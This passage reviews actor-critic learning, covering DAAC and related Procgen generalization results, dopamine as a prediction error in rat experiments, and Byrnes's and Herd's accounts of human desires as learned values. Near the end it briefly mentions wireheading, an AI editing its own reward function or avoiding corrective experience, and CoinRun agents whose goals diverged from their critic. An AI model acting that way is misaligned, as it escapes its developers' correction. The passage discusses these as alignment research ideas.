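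Features that help to predict value can also make a policy generalize worse. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two levels of the game Ninja that look nearly the same at the start except for their backgrounds. The best first action in both is to move right. But a PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 for the other, so with a reward of 10 at the goal and γ = 0.99, the starting values would be about 7.9 and 6.1. A critic can predict these values by learning that a black background means a short level and a blue one a long level. This association is useless in new levels, and if the critic and policy share layers, it can affect the policy too.

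Their method, DAAC, keeps value prediction out of the policy network and also trains that network to predict advantages. An extension, IDAAC, also discourages features that reveal which of two moments in an episode came first. The table gives scores across the 16 Procgen games as percentages of PPO's, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Does value prediction train the policy's features? | Training levels | New levels |
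|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | Yes, in a separate phase | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | No | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | No | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on the training levels, while DAAC and IDAAC did best on new ones. Raileanu and Fergus also tested a version of DAAC whose policy network predicted value instead of advantage. This version did worse than DAAC on new levels of four games, even though it still had a separate critic. This is fairly direct evidence that learning to predict value changes what a policy relies on. But the scores don't show whether the weaker agents pursued a different goal or were simply less capable in unfamiliar levels.

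They also found that shared-network agents with less accurate critics tended to generalize better. This is weaker evidence, because the agents had trained on different numbers of levels, from 200 to 10,000. Training on more levels makes values harder to memorize and also helps a policy generalize, so the critic's accuracy may not have affected generalization.

### What the actor takes from a separate critic

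When the actor and critic share no layers, the critic can influence the actor only through the advantage estimates. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measured what each network encodes in this case.

They explain why the actor and critic should use different features by describing an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It accepts or rejects each part, and accepting a defective one ends the episode early. The actor only needs information about whether the current part is defective, while the critic needs the number of parts left. With only the ideal critic's features, the actor couldn't distinguish good parts from defective ones, so its best policy would be to reject everything.

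The next table shows how the information in each network's features changed when PPO agents trained on Procgen had separate networks instead of shared layers.

| Information in the features | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one step to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

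The actor's features contained more information about value, which is surprising because the actor was not trained to predict value. Changes to the critic's training objective often affected the actor's features in the same way, though less strongly.

Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The actor might have become better at extracting the same information as its critic, which would be a form of inheritance. Or the critic might have led the policy into situations whose observations contained more of that information. To distinguish these, they divided the information in the actor's features by the information available in its observations. For example, if the available information about value rises from 2 to 2.7 bits and the information in the features rises from 1 to 1.35 bits, the features contain 35 percent more, but the actor still extracts half of what is available.

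In PPO, this fraction did not change significantly, but the observations contained more information about value. The critic apparently influenced which states the policy visited without making the actor better at extracting value information. This is some of the most direct evidence on the inheritance claim, and it counts against the idea that the actor copies its critic's features through δ. But these measurements cover only information, and two actors can extract the same information and use it to pursue different goals.

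Garcin and colleagues attribute the critic's influence on the policy to its role as a baseline. But a pure baseline can't change the average update. They used generalized advantage estimation, which bootstraps from the critic, so bootstrapping is the more likely cause. The influence generally made performance worse. In one case, a training objective that made the critic's features reflect differences in value hurt PPO agents. Training the actor to predict advantages made no noticeable difference on its own, but it improved performance sharply when added to that objective.

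Researchers disagree about how well plain PPO works with separate networks. Raileanu and Fergus cite results from Cobbe and colleagues in which separating the networks made training drastically worse. Garcin and colleagues found that separate networks did better than a shared network with four times as many parameters. The two setups may have differed in tuning, so comparing shared and separate networks in CoinRun would require tuning both carefully.

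### Creatures that inherit their evaluations

In all these experiments, the critic learns from reward. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, simulated creatures that received no reward at all. Each creature inherited an action network, which chose its movements, and an evaluation network, which rated its situation. The evaluation network stayed fixed during the creature's life, while the action network learned only from changes in the rating:

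reinforcement = E(now) − E(before)

This is δ with a reward of 0 and γ = 1. Suppose a creature's evaluation network rates being next to a certain plant at 0.6 and open ground at 0.2. Approaching the plant then gives a reinforcement of +0.4 and leaving it gives −0.4, whether the plant is food or poison. Only evolution can correct the rating, which is fixed during the creature's life. Creatures whose ratings lead them to food tend to leave more offspring.

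*Learning and evolution* explains the appeal of this design. A creature's senses constantly give it information, but only very indirectly show how well it is doing. Evolution may be able to turn this information into a reinforcement signal that the creature generates itself. *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (2019) describes a later design with the same division, in which offspring inherit the genes for the reinforcement module but nothing their parents learned.

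These creatures are the purest case of reinforcement by an evaluator, but they are weak evidence about critics because their evaluation network doesn't learn to predict reward. During a creature's life, the evaluation network serves more as the standard than as an estimate of that standard. The action network receives only a number at each step, so it may still learn habits that lead to low ratings in new surroundings, much as the CoinRun agents ran past the place their critic valued most.

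## Learned reinforcers in animals and people

Animals inherit some of their evaluations, as Ackley and Littman's creatures did, but they learn many others. A rat finds sugar rewarding without training, but a flash of light means little to it until the light has repeatedly come before food. After that, the light can strengthen actions that have never produced food.

### How a cue becomes a reinforcer

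Psychologists call this effect conditioned reinforcement. *The amygdala*, a review of that brain region, defines a procedure to test for it. Researchers first present a cue followed by food until the animal treats the cue as a sign of food. Then they stop giving food and introduce two levers, one that produces the cue and one that does nothing. If the animal comes to prefer the first lever, the cue has reinforced a new action.

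Gerdjikov, Baker and Beninger (2010), in *Amphetamine-induced enhancement of responding for conditioned reward in rats*, used three seconds of darkness as the cue. On each of four training days, the lights in the cage went off 80 times. A food pellet followed every dark period on the first day and a random third of them on the other days, because occasional pairing tends to produce a stronger reinforcer. On four later test days, the rats had two levers, neither of which produced food. The 36 rats that had received this training pressed the lever that turned off the lights more often than they pressed the other one. Two control groups of 12 rats had experienced only the darkness or only the food, and neither group significantly preferred that lever.

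An actor-critic learner would behave similarly. Suppose the critic values the darkness at 1 and the lit cage at 0, with no discounting. Pressing the lever gives δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, as much reinforcement as a pellet worth 1. When the lights come back on without food, δ = −1, and the critic lowers its estimate for darkness. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate falls to about 0.12 after 20 unrewarded dark periods.

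*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025), a review of how people and animals acquire new incentives, reports that conditioned reinforcers do wear out like this. But the loss may not be complete. In ordinary conditioning, a response that has disappeared in one cage often returns in another, or after some time. Rigoli notes that researchers don't yet know whether conditioned reinforcers recover in the same way.

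### Dopamine as a prediction error

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send signals to the frontal cortex and the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. In 1997, the neuroscientists Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the brief bursts and pauses in these neurons' firing match the TD error. The table shows the match for food worth 1 and a cue that comes without warning, again with no discounting.

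| Event | δ | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Food without any cue | +1 | Burst |
| A cue that always comes before food | +1 | Burst |
| Food after this cue | 0 | Little change |
| No food after this cue | −1 | Pause |

*The causal role between phasic midbrain dopamine signals and learning* (Aquili, 2014) describes how the dopamine burst follows the food early in training and moves to the cue over repeated pairings. A cue that predicts food only half the time has a value of 0.5, and animals' dopamine response to it is roughly half as large as their response to a cue that always predicts food. The match isn't exact, because dopamine doesn't measure reward on a fixed scale. Four pellets produce a strong response in an animal that has recently received at most four, but a much weaker one in an animal that has sometimes received ten.

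Barto pointed out in 1995 that dopamine neurons resemble the adaptive critic, and with Houk and Adams he proposed that circuits in the basal ganglia work as an actor and a critic. He warned against equating the actor with the whole animal, because an animal probably contains many actor-critic subsystems, only some of which directly control its movements. In the proposal with Houk and Adams, the actor's "actions" are signals that influence the frontal cortex.

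Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the circuit that does the subtraction. They stimulated neurons in a part of the striatum that seems to specialize in learning values. If these neurons represent value, a short pulse of activity should produce a positive error when it starts and a negative one when it ends. As predicted, stimulating them first excited and then inhibited the dopamine neurons.

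None of this shows that the bursts cause learning. A natural reward raises the firing of dopamine neurons for only about 200 milliseconds, whereas most early experiments changed dopamine levels for far longer. Optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, allowed researchers to imitate the short burst. *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* reports that an imitated burst is enough to reinforce an action. Rats normally learn little about a cue when another cue already predicts the reward. In other experiments, an artificial burst at the moment of reward caused them to learn about such a cue.

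### Silencing dopamine at a learned cue

The burst at a learned cue matters more for an analogy with critics than the burst at food, because no reward is present when the cue appears. The burst at the cue could be the error δ, which is positive because the cue has raised the estimate of future reward, or it could be the estimate V itself. Maes and colleagues (2020) used two tests to distinguish these possibilities, and the review *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* (2021) discusses their work.

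In one test, 16 rats first learned to associate a visual cue with food. They then heard new sounds before the cue, and no food followed. Normally, such a sound also becomes a sign of food, an effect called second-order conditioning, because the arrival of the visual cue produces a positive δ that raises the sound's value. For one sound, a laser silenced the rats' dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds, starting half a second before the visual cue. For a comparison sound, the laser came on two to three minutes after the trial. When the rats later heard the sounds alone, they spent less time at the food port during the first sound than during the comparison sound.

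This result fits both possibilities, because without V there would be no δ either. The other test used blocking, in which an established cue prevents learning about a new one. If a visual cue already predicts food, the food produces no error, so a sound that accompanies the cue gains little value. If the burst carried the cue's value, silencing the burst should make the food surprising again and let the rat learn about the sound.

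| Question | If the burst is δ | If the burst is V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does silencing impair second-order conditioning? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does silencing impair blocking? | No | Yes | No |

The results support δ, but the statistical evidence is not overwhelming. The reported P value of 0.03 for second-order conditioning comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. However, a separate group of rats showed the same effect, and rats without the light-sensitive protein learned about both sounds.

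A learned value can thus train a further association through dopamine, much as a critic's estimate for one state trains its estimate for the preceding state. But Maes and colleagues measured how much the rats expected food, not whether the cue strengthened a new action. The food also kept its value throughout, so their experiment does not show whether a learned value can persist after its reward loses value.

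### When the food loses its value

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, tested whether rats press a lever for a food cue only to get the food. According to Rigoli, rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar water unattractive by giving it with lithium chloride, which made the rats sick. Afterwards, the rats still learned to press a lever that produced the cue.

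Of the animal experiments here, this one bears most directly on whether a learned value can persist after its reward loses value. The cue reinforced a new action after the rats had stopped wanting the reward paired with it. An ordinary critic would do the same if the rats got sick in the absence of the cue, because there would be no prediction error at the cue to lower its estimate. Similarly, when the ball moved to the other end of the corridor, the agent's critic kept reinforcing turns toward the old location until experience corrected it.

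Gerdjikov and colleagues ran a similar test with 27 rats. Some rats received food pellets paired with lithium chloride, and others received pellets paired with harmless saline. The lithium chloride greatly reduced how many pellets the rats ate, but it had no significant effect on how much they pressed the levers (p = 0.11). Because some rats also received amphetamine, there were four groups of only about seven rats each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result is consistent with the finding of Parkinson and colleagues but adds only modest support.

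Rigoli takes the persistence as proof that the rats valued the cue for its own sake, which seems too strong. Lithium chloride makes an animal avoid one food, but a hungry rat may still treat the cue as a sign of something good to eat. Parkinson and colleagues themselves suggested that a cue might evoke such a general expectation. The rats may also have pressed out of habit, built up by a positive δ after each press, rather than to get the cue. An experimenter could test this by switching the functions of the two levers. A rat that wanted the cue should change levers as soon as it noticed the switch, while a rat pressing out of habit should keep pressing the old one for some time.

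Some responses to a cue do depend on the current value of the food it predicts. Rigoli describes an experiment by Rescorla in which animals learned that a light predicted food and then that a tone predicted the light. After the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. The response to the light apparently depended on expecting the food, while the tone had gained a value of its own. Rescorla did not test whether the tone could reinforce a new action after devaluation. In other experiments, rats kept approaching a cue after its reward lost value but went less often to the place where the reward arrived.

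Knowing that a cue leads to food also doesn't seem to be enough to make the cue reinforcing. In *Preconditioned cues have no value* (2017), rats first experienced two neutral cues, A followed by B, and then B followed by sucrose. They could have inferred that A would lead to sucrose, but A did not work as a conditioned reinforcer. This suggests that a cue's reinforcing value is usually a stored estimate rather than one the animal works out when it sees the cue.

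In Rigoli's account, such a stored value can enter the reward function that a person or animal uses for planning. Marklund and colleagues found that mixing value and reward in this way could trap an agent at a means to its goal. Rigoli suggests that evolution may have favored the mixture anyway because planning all the way to food or safety takes too much computation. Money, for example, is useful in so many situations that seeking it directly saves a great deal of planning.

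### What does dopamine teach?

Even if dopamine bursts at learned cues work as teaching signals, they may not teach value. Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, activated rats' dopamine neurons in three experiments while the rats were learning which events followed which cues. The rats learned to associate the cues with the later events, whether or not those events were rewarding, but the cues did not gain value. A critic's δ only measures how much better or worse things went than predicted, so it could not teach such associations by itself.

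Conditioned reinforcement may also depend less on dopamine than the critic analogy implies. In experiments by Gerdjikov and colleagues, a medium dose of amphetamine, which strengthens dopamine signaling, increased pressing for the cue. But this effect was significant only on the first of the four test days, while the preference for the lever lasted through all four. In earlier work they cite, destroying dopamine connections in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, disrupted amphetamine's effect but not conditioned reinforcement itself. They suggest that two processes may maintain the pressing, only one of which depends on this dopamine pathway.

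*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong and colleagues, 2022) poses a more radical challenge to the TD account. It proposes that animals learn mainly backward, from a reward to the cues that came before it, rather than forward, from a cue to the reward it predicts. If a light comes before every food pellet but only one light in ten leads to a pellet, the probability of food given the light is 0.1, while the probability that the light came before a given pellet is 1. Jeong and colleagues ran eight tests, and in every animal the results contradicted the TD account and fit their own algorithm, ANCCR.

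Later experiments have produced mixed evidence. Qian and colleagues gave mice extra rewards between trials. The mice's anticipatory licking and their dopamine response to the original cue both declined when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a different cue announced them. Qian and colleagues concluded that ANCCR could not explain this difference but that a suitable TD model could. In such a model, waiting has a higher value if an unannounced reward might come at any moment, so the original cue raises the value estimate by less.

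*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends ANCCR by arguing that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. This could preserve the original cue's association with the reward as long as every reward follows some cue. Rewards without any cue would weaken both cues' associations. The results of Qian and colleagues therefore don't rule out backward learning, though this defense depends on how much the mice generalized between the cues.

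In both accounts, dopamine helps an animal learn, but they differ on whether it updates something like a critic's forecast. The persistence of conditioned reinforcement after devaluation is a behavioral finding, so it would hold even if the TD account of dopamine were wrong.

### Dopamine that rises on the way to a reward

Dopamine often rises steadily as an animal runs toward a familiar reward, which is another problem for the TD account. A well-trained critic should produce no error on a predictable route, so some researchers concluded that the rising signal, or ramp, represents value itself.

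A model published as an *eLife* preprint in 2026 explains ramps as prediction errors instead. It assumes that the brain has two estimates of value: a cached one, V, which it learns gradually through δ as a critic does, and an inferred one, M, which it works out from knowledge of the environment. The model mixes the two into

N(s) = kM(s) + (1 − k)V(s)

and then computes

δ = r + γN(s′) − V(s)

Inferred value thus affects the target but not the prediction that the learner subtracts. In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose an animal already knows that the exit gives a reward of 1, so it infers values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, while its cached values are still 0. With k = 0.5, the step into s2 gives δ = 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, and the step into s3 gives δ = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The error ramps up as the animal approaches the exit. Once the cached values equal the inferred ones, both errors are 0.

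If the learner also subtracted N(s) instead of V(s), both of these early errors would be 0, and the error at the exit would drop from 1 to 0.5. The inferred values would then slow learning instead of helping it. In simulations, this version did learn more slowly than ordinary TD learning, while the proposed version learned faster.

The model fits several observations. Ramps faded in mice that ran along the same track for a long time, and returned when researchers changed the rewards at its ends. When a rat found a reward at a goal in a maze, its ramp was larger on its next visit there, even if it took a different route. When researchers suddenly moved mice forward in a virtual corridor, the animals' dopamine jumped briefly, as it should if it signals changes in value. The model does not explain how the brain computes M or chooses k. It predicts that silencing the pathway from the frontal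 cortex to the dopamine neurons would abolish the ramps.

The timing of trials may be a problem for the 2026 model. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) reports that mice showed ramps only when the gap between trials was short compared with the trial itself. In the model, every run ends at its goal, so the length of the gap has no obvious role.

If inferred values generally train cached ones, a learned value should not last as long after its reward is devalued. With k = 0.5, a cue with a cached value of 1 and an inferred value of 0 after devaluation would reinforce a lever press by only 0.5. The rats in Parkinson and colleagues' study may not have made this inference, or it may have had little weight. The model predicts quick inference mainly when an animal is moving toward a known goal and can judge how far away it is, so the devaluation results don't strictly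 conflict with it.

### Desires as a learned value function

Evidence about acquired values in people is much more limited. Rigoli cites a gambling task in which people avoided options whose payoff came with a cue previously linked to punishment. People also tend to keep the ethical values they acquire when young. But studies of conditioned reinforcement have mostly used concrete cues such as lights and tones. Rigoli suggests that someone who has learned to value religious services, traditional clothes and obedience to parents might infer an abstract value such as respect for tradition, but calls this idea speculative.

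In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, claims more broadly that human intelligence works much like a reinforcement learner that plans with a learned model of the world. In his view, a person's desires correspond to a learned value function that evaluates possible plans. Innate reward circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, keep editing this function. If a plan seemed desirable but turned out unpleasant, they make similar plans less attractive.

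The editing process has no model of the world or of why a reward occurred. It adjusts the value of whatever the person was thinking about at the time, so desires can differ from reward and even contradict each other. The same plan may seem attractive or unattractive depending on how the person thinks about it.

Byrnes uses blocking to explain why people don't simply desire the reward signal itself (wireheading). A child learns that candy predicts a certain reward, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict it too. Because candy already predicts the reward fully, the prediction error δ is zero and the idea of brain signals gains no value. Byrnes still expects almost everyone to have a weak desire for the reward signal.

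This view resembles Turner's argument that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal. But in Byrnes's account, the agent uses its learned value function in every decision, as AlphaZero does, so a separate policy doesn't need to learn the value function's standard.

Byrnes has argued that in AI that keeps learning, errors in the value function usually correct themselves, because the agent tries what it overvalues and finds out it was wrong. The exceptions are when the agent does something irreversible, such as editing its own reward function, or deliberately avoids the experience that would correct the error.

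Byrnes also describes a way for desires to change without new experience. Parts of the brain may learn to predict specific consequences of a plan, such as eating salt, while the hypothalamus and brainstem assign value to those consequences based on the body's current needs. An animal short of salt could then start to want something salty at once, faster than a single stored value for each cue could adjust.

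### Are human preferences a critic's estimates?

Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain's dopamine system, proposes that human preferences are largely the estimates of a critic. In his account, the basal ganglia act much like an actor, and the amygdala and related areas much like a critic. On this view, people who say they value freedom have learned to associate the concept with good outcomes, so thinking of it would produce a dopamine response.

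Herd acknowledges that this goes well beyond the data. Most of the precise measurements come from animals predicting simple rewards a few seconds ahead. But brain scans show similar responses to money and social approval in people, and monkeys' dopamine neurons respond to advance information about a water reward even when the information can't change how much water the monkeys get. These results are consistent with a critic that also handles abstract things, but they don't show that it determines what people prefer.

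One commenter doubted that such an open-ended critic could work, because a person could get reinforcement just by imagining good things. The commenter found a fixed set of social motives a more plausible basis for human values. Herd replied that imagined events probably have weaker effects than real ones. Someone who spends the afternoon daydreaming about meat will be hungry in the evening, and the critic can learn from that disappointment.

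Herd thinks a critic could also be useful for AI safety. If one component determined how much an AI valued each concept, engineers could prompt the AI to think about human flourishing, find the active concepts and raise their values directly. This might be easier than rewarding good behavior and guessing what the AI had learned from it. Engineers would still have to decide what the AI should value, find the right concepts and keep the values assigned to them from changing later.

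### The heroin objection

Another commenter argued that a person's preferences should be looked for in the actor, not the critic. Heroin would strongly excite the commenter's reward system, but the commenter does not want it. The critic trains the actor, so a person's present preferences depend on what the critic has reinforced so far, not on how it would respond to something the person has never tried. In the commenter's view, researchers who examined the reward circuits apart from the rest of the brain would wrongly conclude that the person valued heroin.

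The commenter added that a critic may reinforce some things only as steps toward something else. Early in life, it has to guide an inexperienced learner toward useful discoveries a little at a time. The critic would include reinforcement for these intermediate steps even if the adult didn't value them.

Herd agreed that the actor controls much of human behavior, but said that it acts as the critic trained it to. He described the critic as in charge, apart from errors of generalization. He thought his own decision to avoid heroin depended directly on the critic, because it assigns a very low value to the life of an addict when he imagines it. Someone who didn't think of the consequences might act on a prediction that the drug would feel wonderful. If a person became addicted, Herd expected both the actor and the critic to change, the critic probably faster.

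The objection partly confuses reward with the critic's estimate. Suppose a person's critic values taking heroin at −5 because of what the person knows about addiction, and the drug would give an immediate reward of +10. If we ignore later consequences, δ would be 10 − (−5) = 15. The response would be strong largely because the critic had not valued heroin beforehand. Avoiding the drug would fit the critic's current estimate and prevent the experience that might raise it. This is one of Byrnes's exceptions, though here the person has good reason to avoid the experience.

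The example therefore shows that human preferences can differ from innate reward, which Herd and Byrnes both accept, but not that they differ from the critic's present estimates. Showing that would require a case in which a person's critic rates an option highly but the person reliably chooses something else when that option is available.

One example is the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues, which ran past the place their critic valued most. An engineer who read the critic to learn where they were going would have been wrong, and editing it after training would not have changed their behavior. Herd's proposal is more promising for systems that use a critic to choose between plans, as he thinks people do when they consider the consequences of an action.
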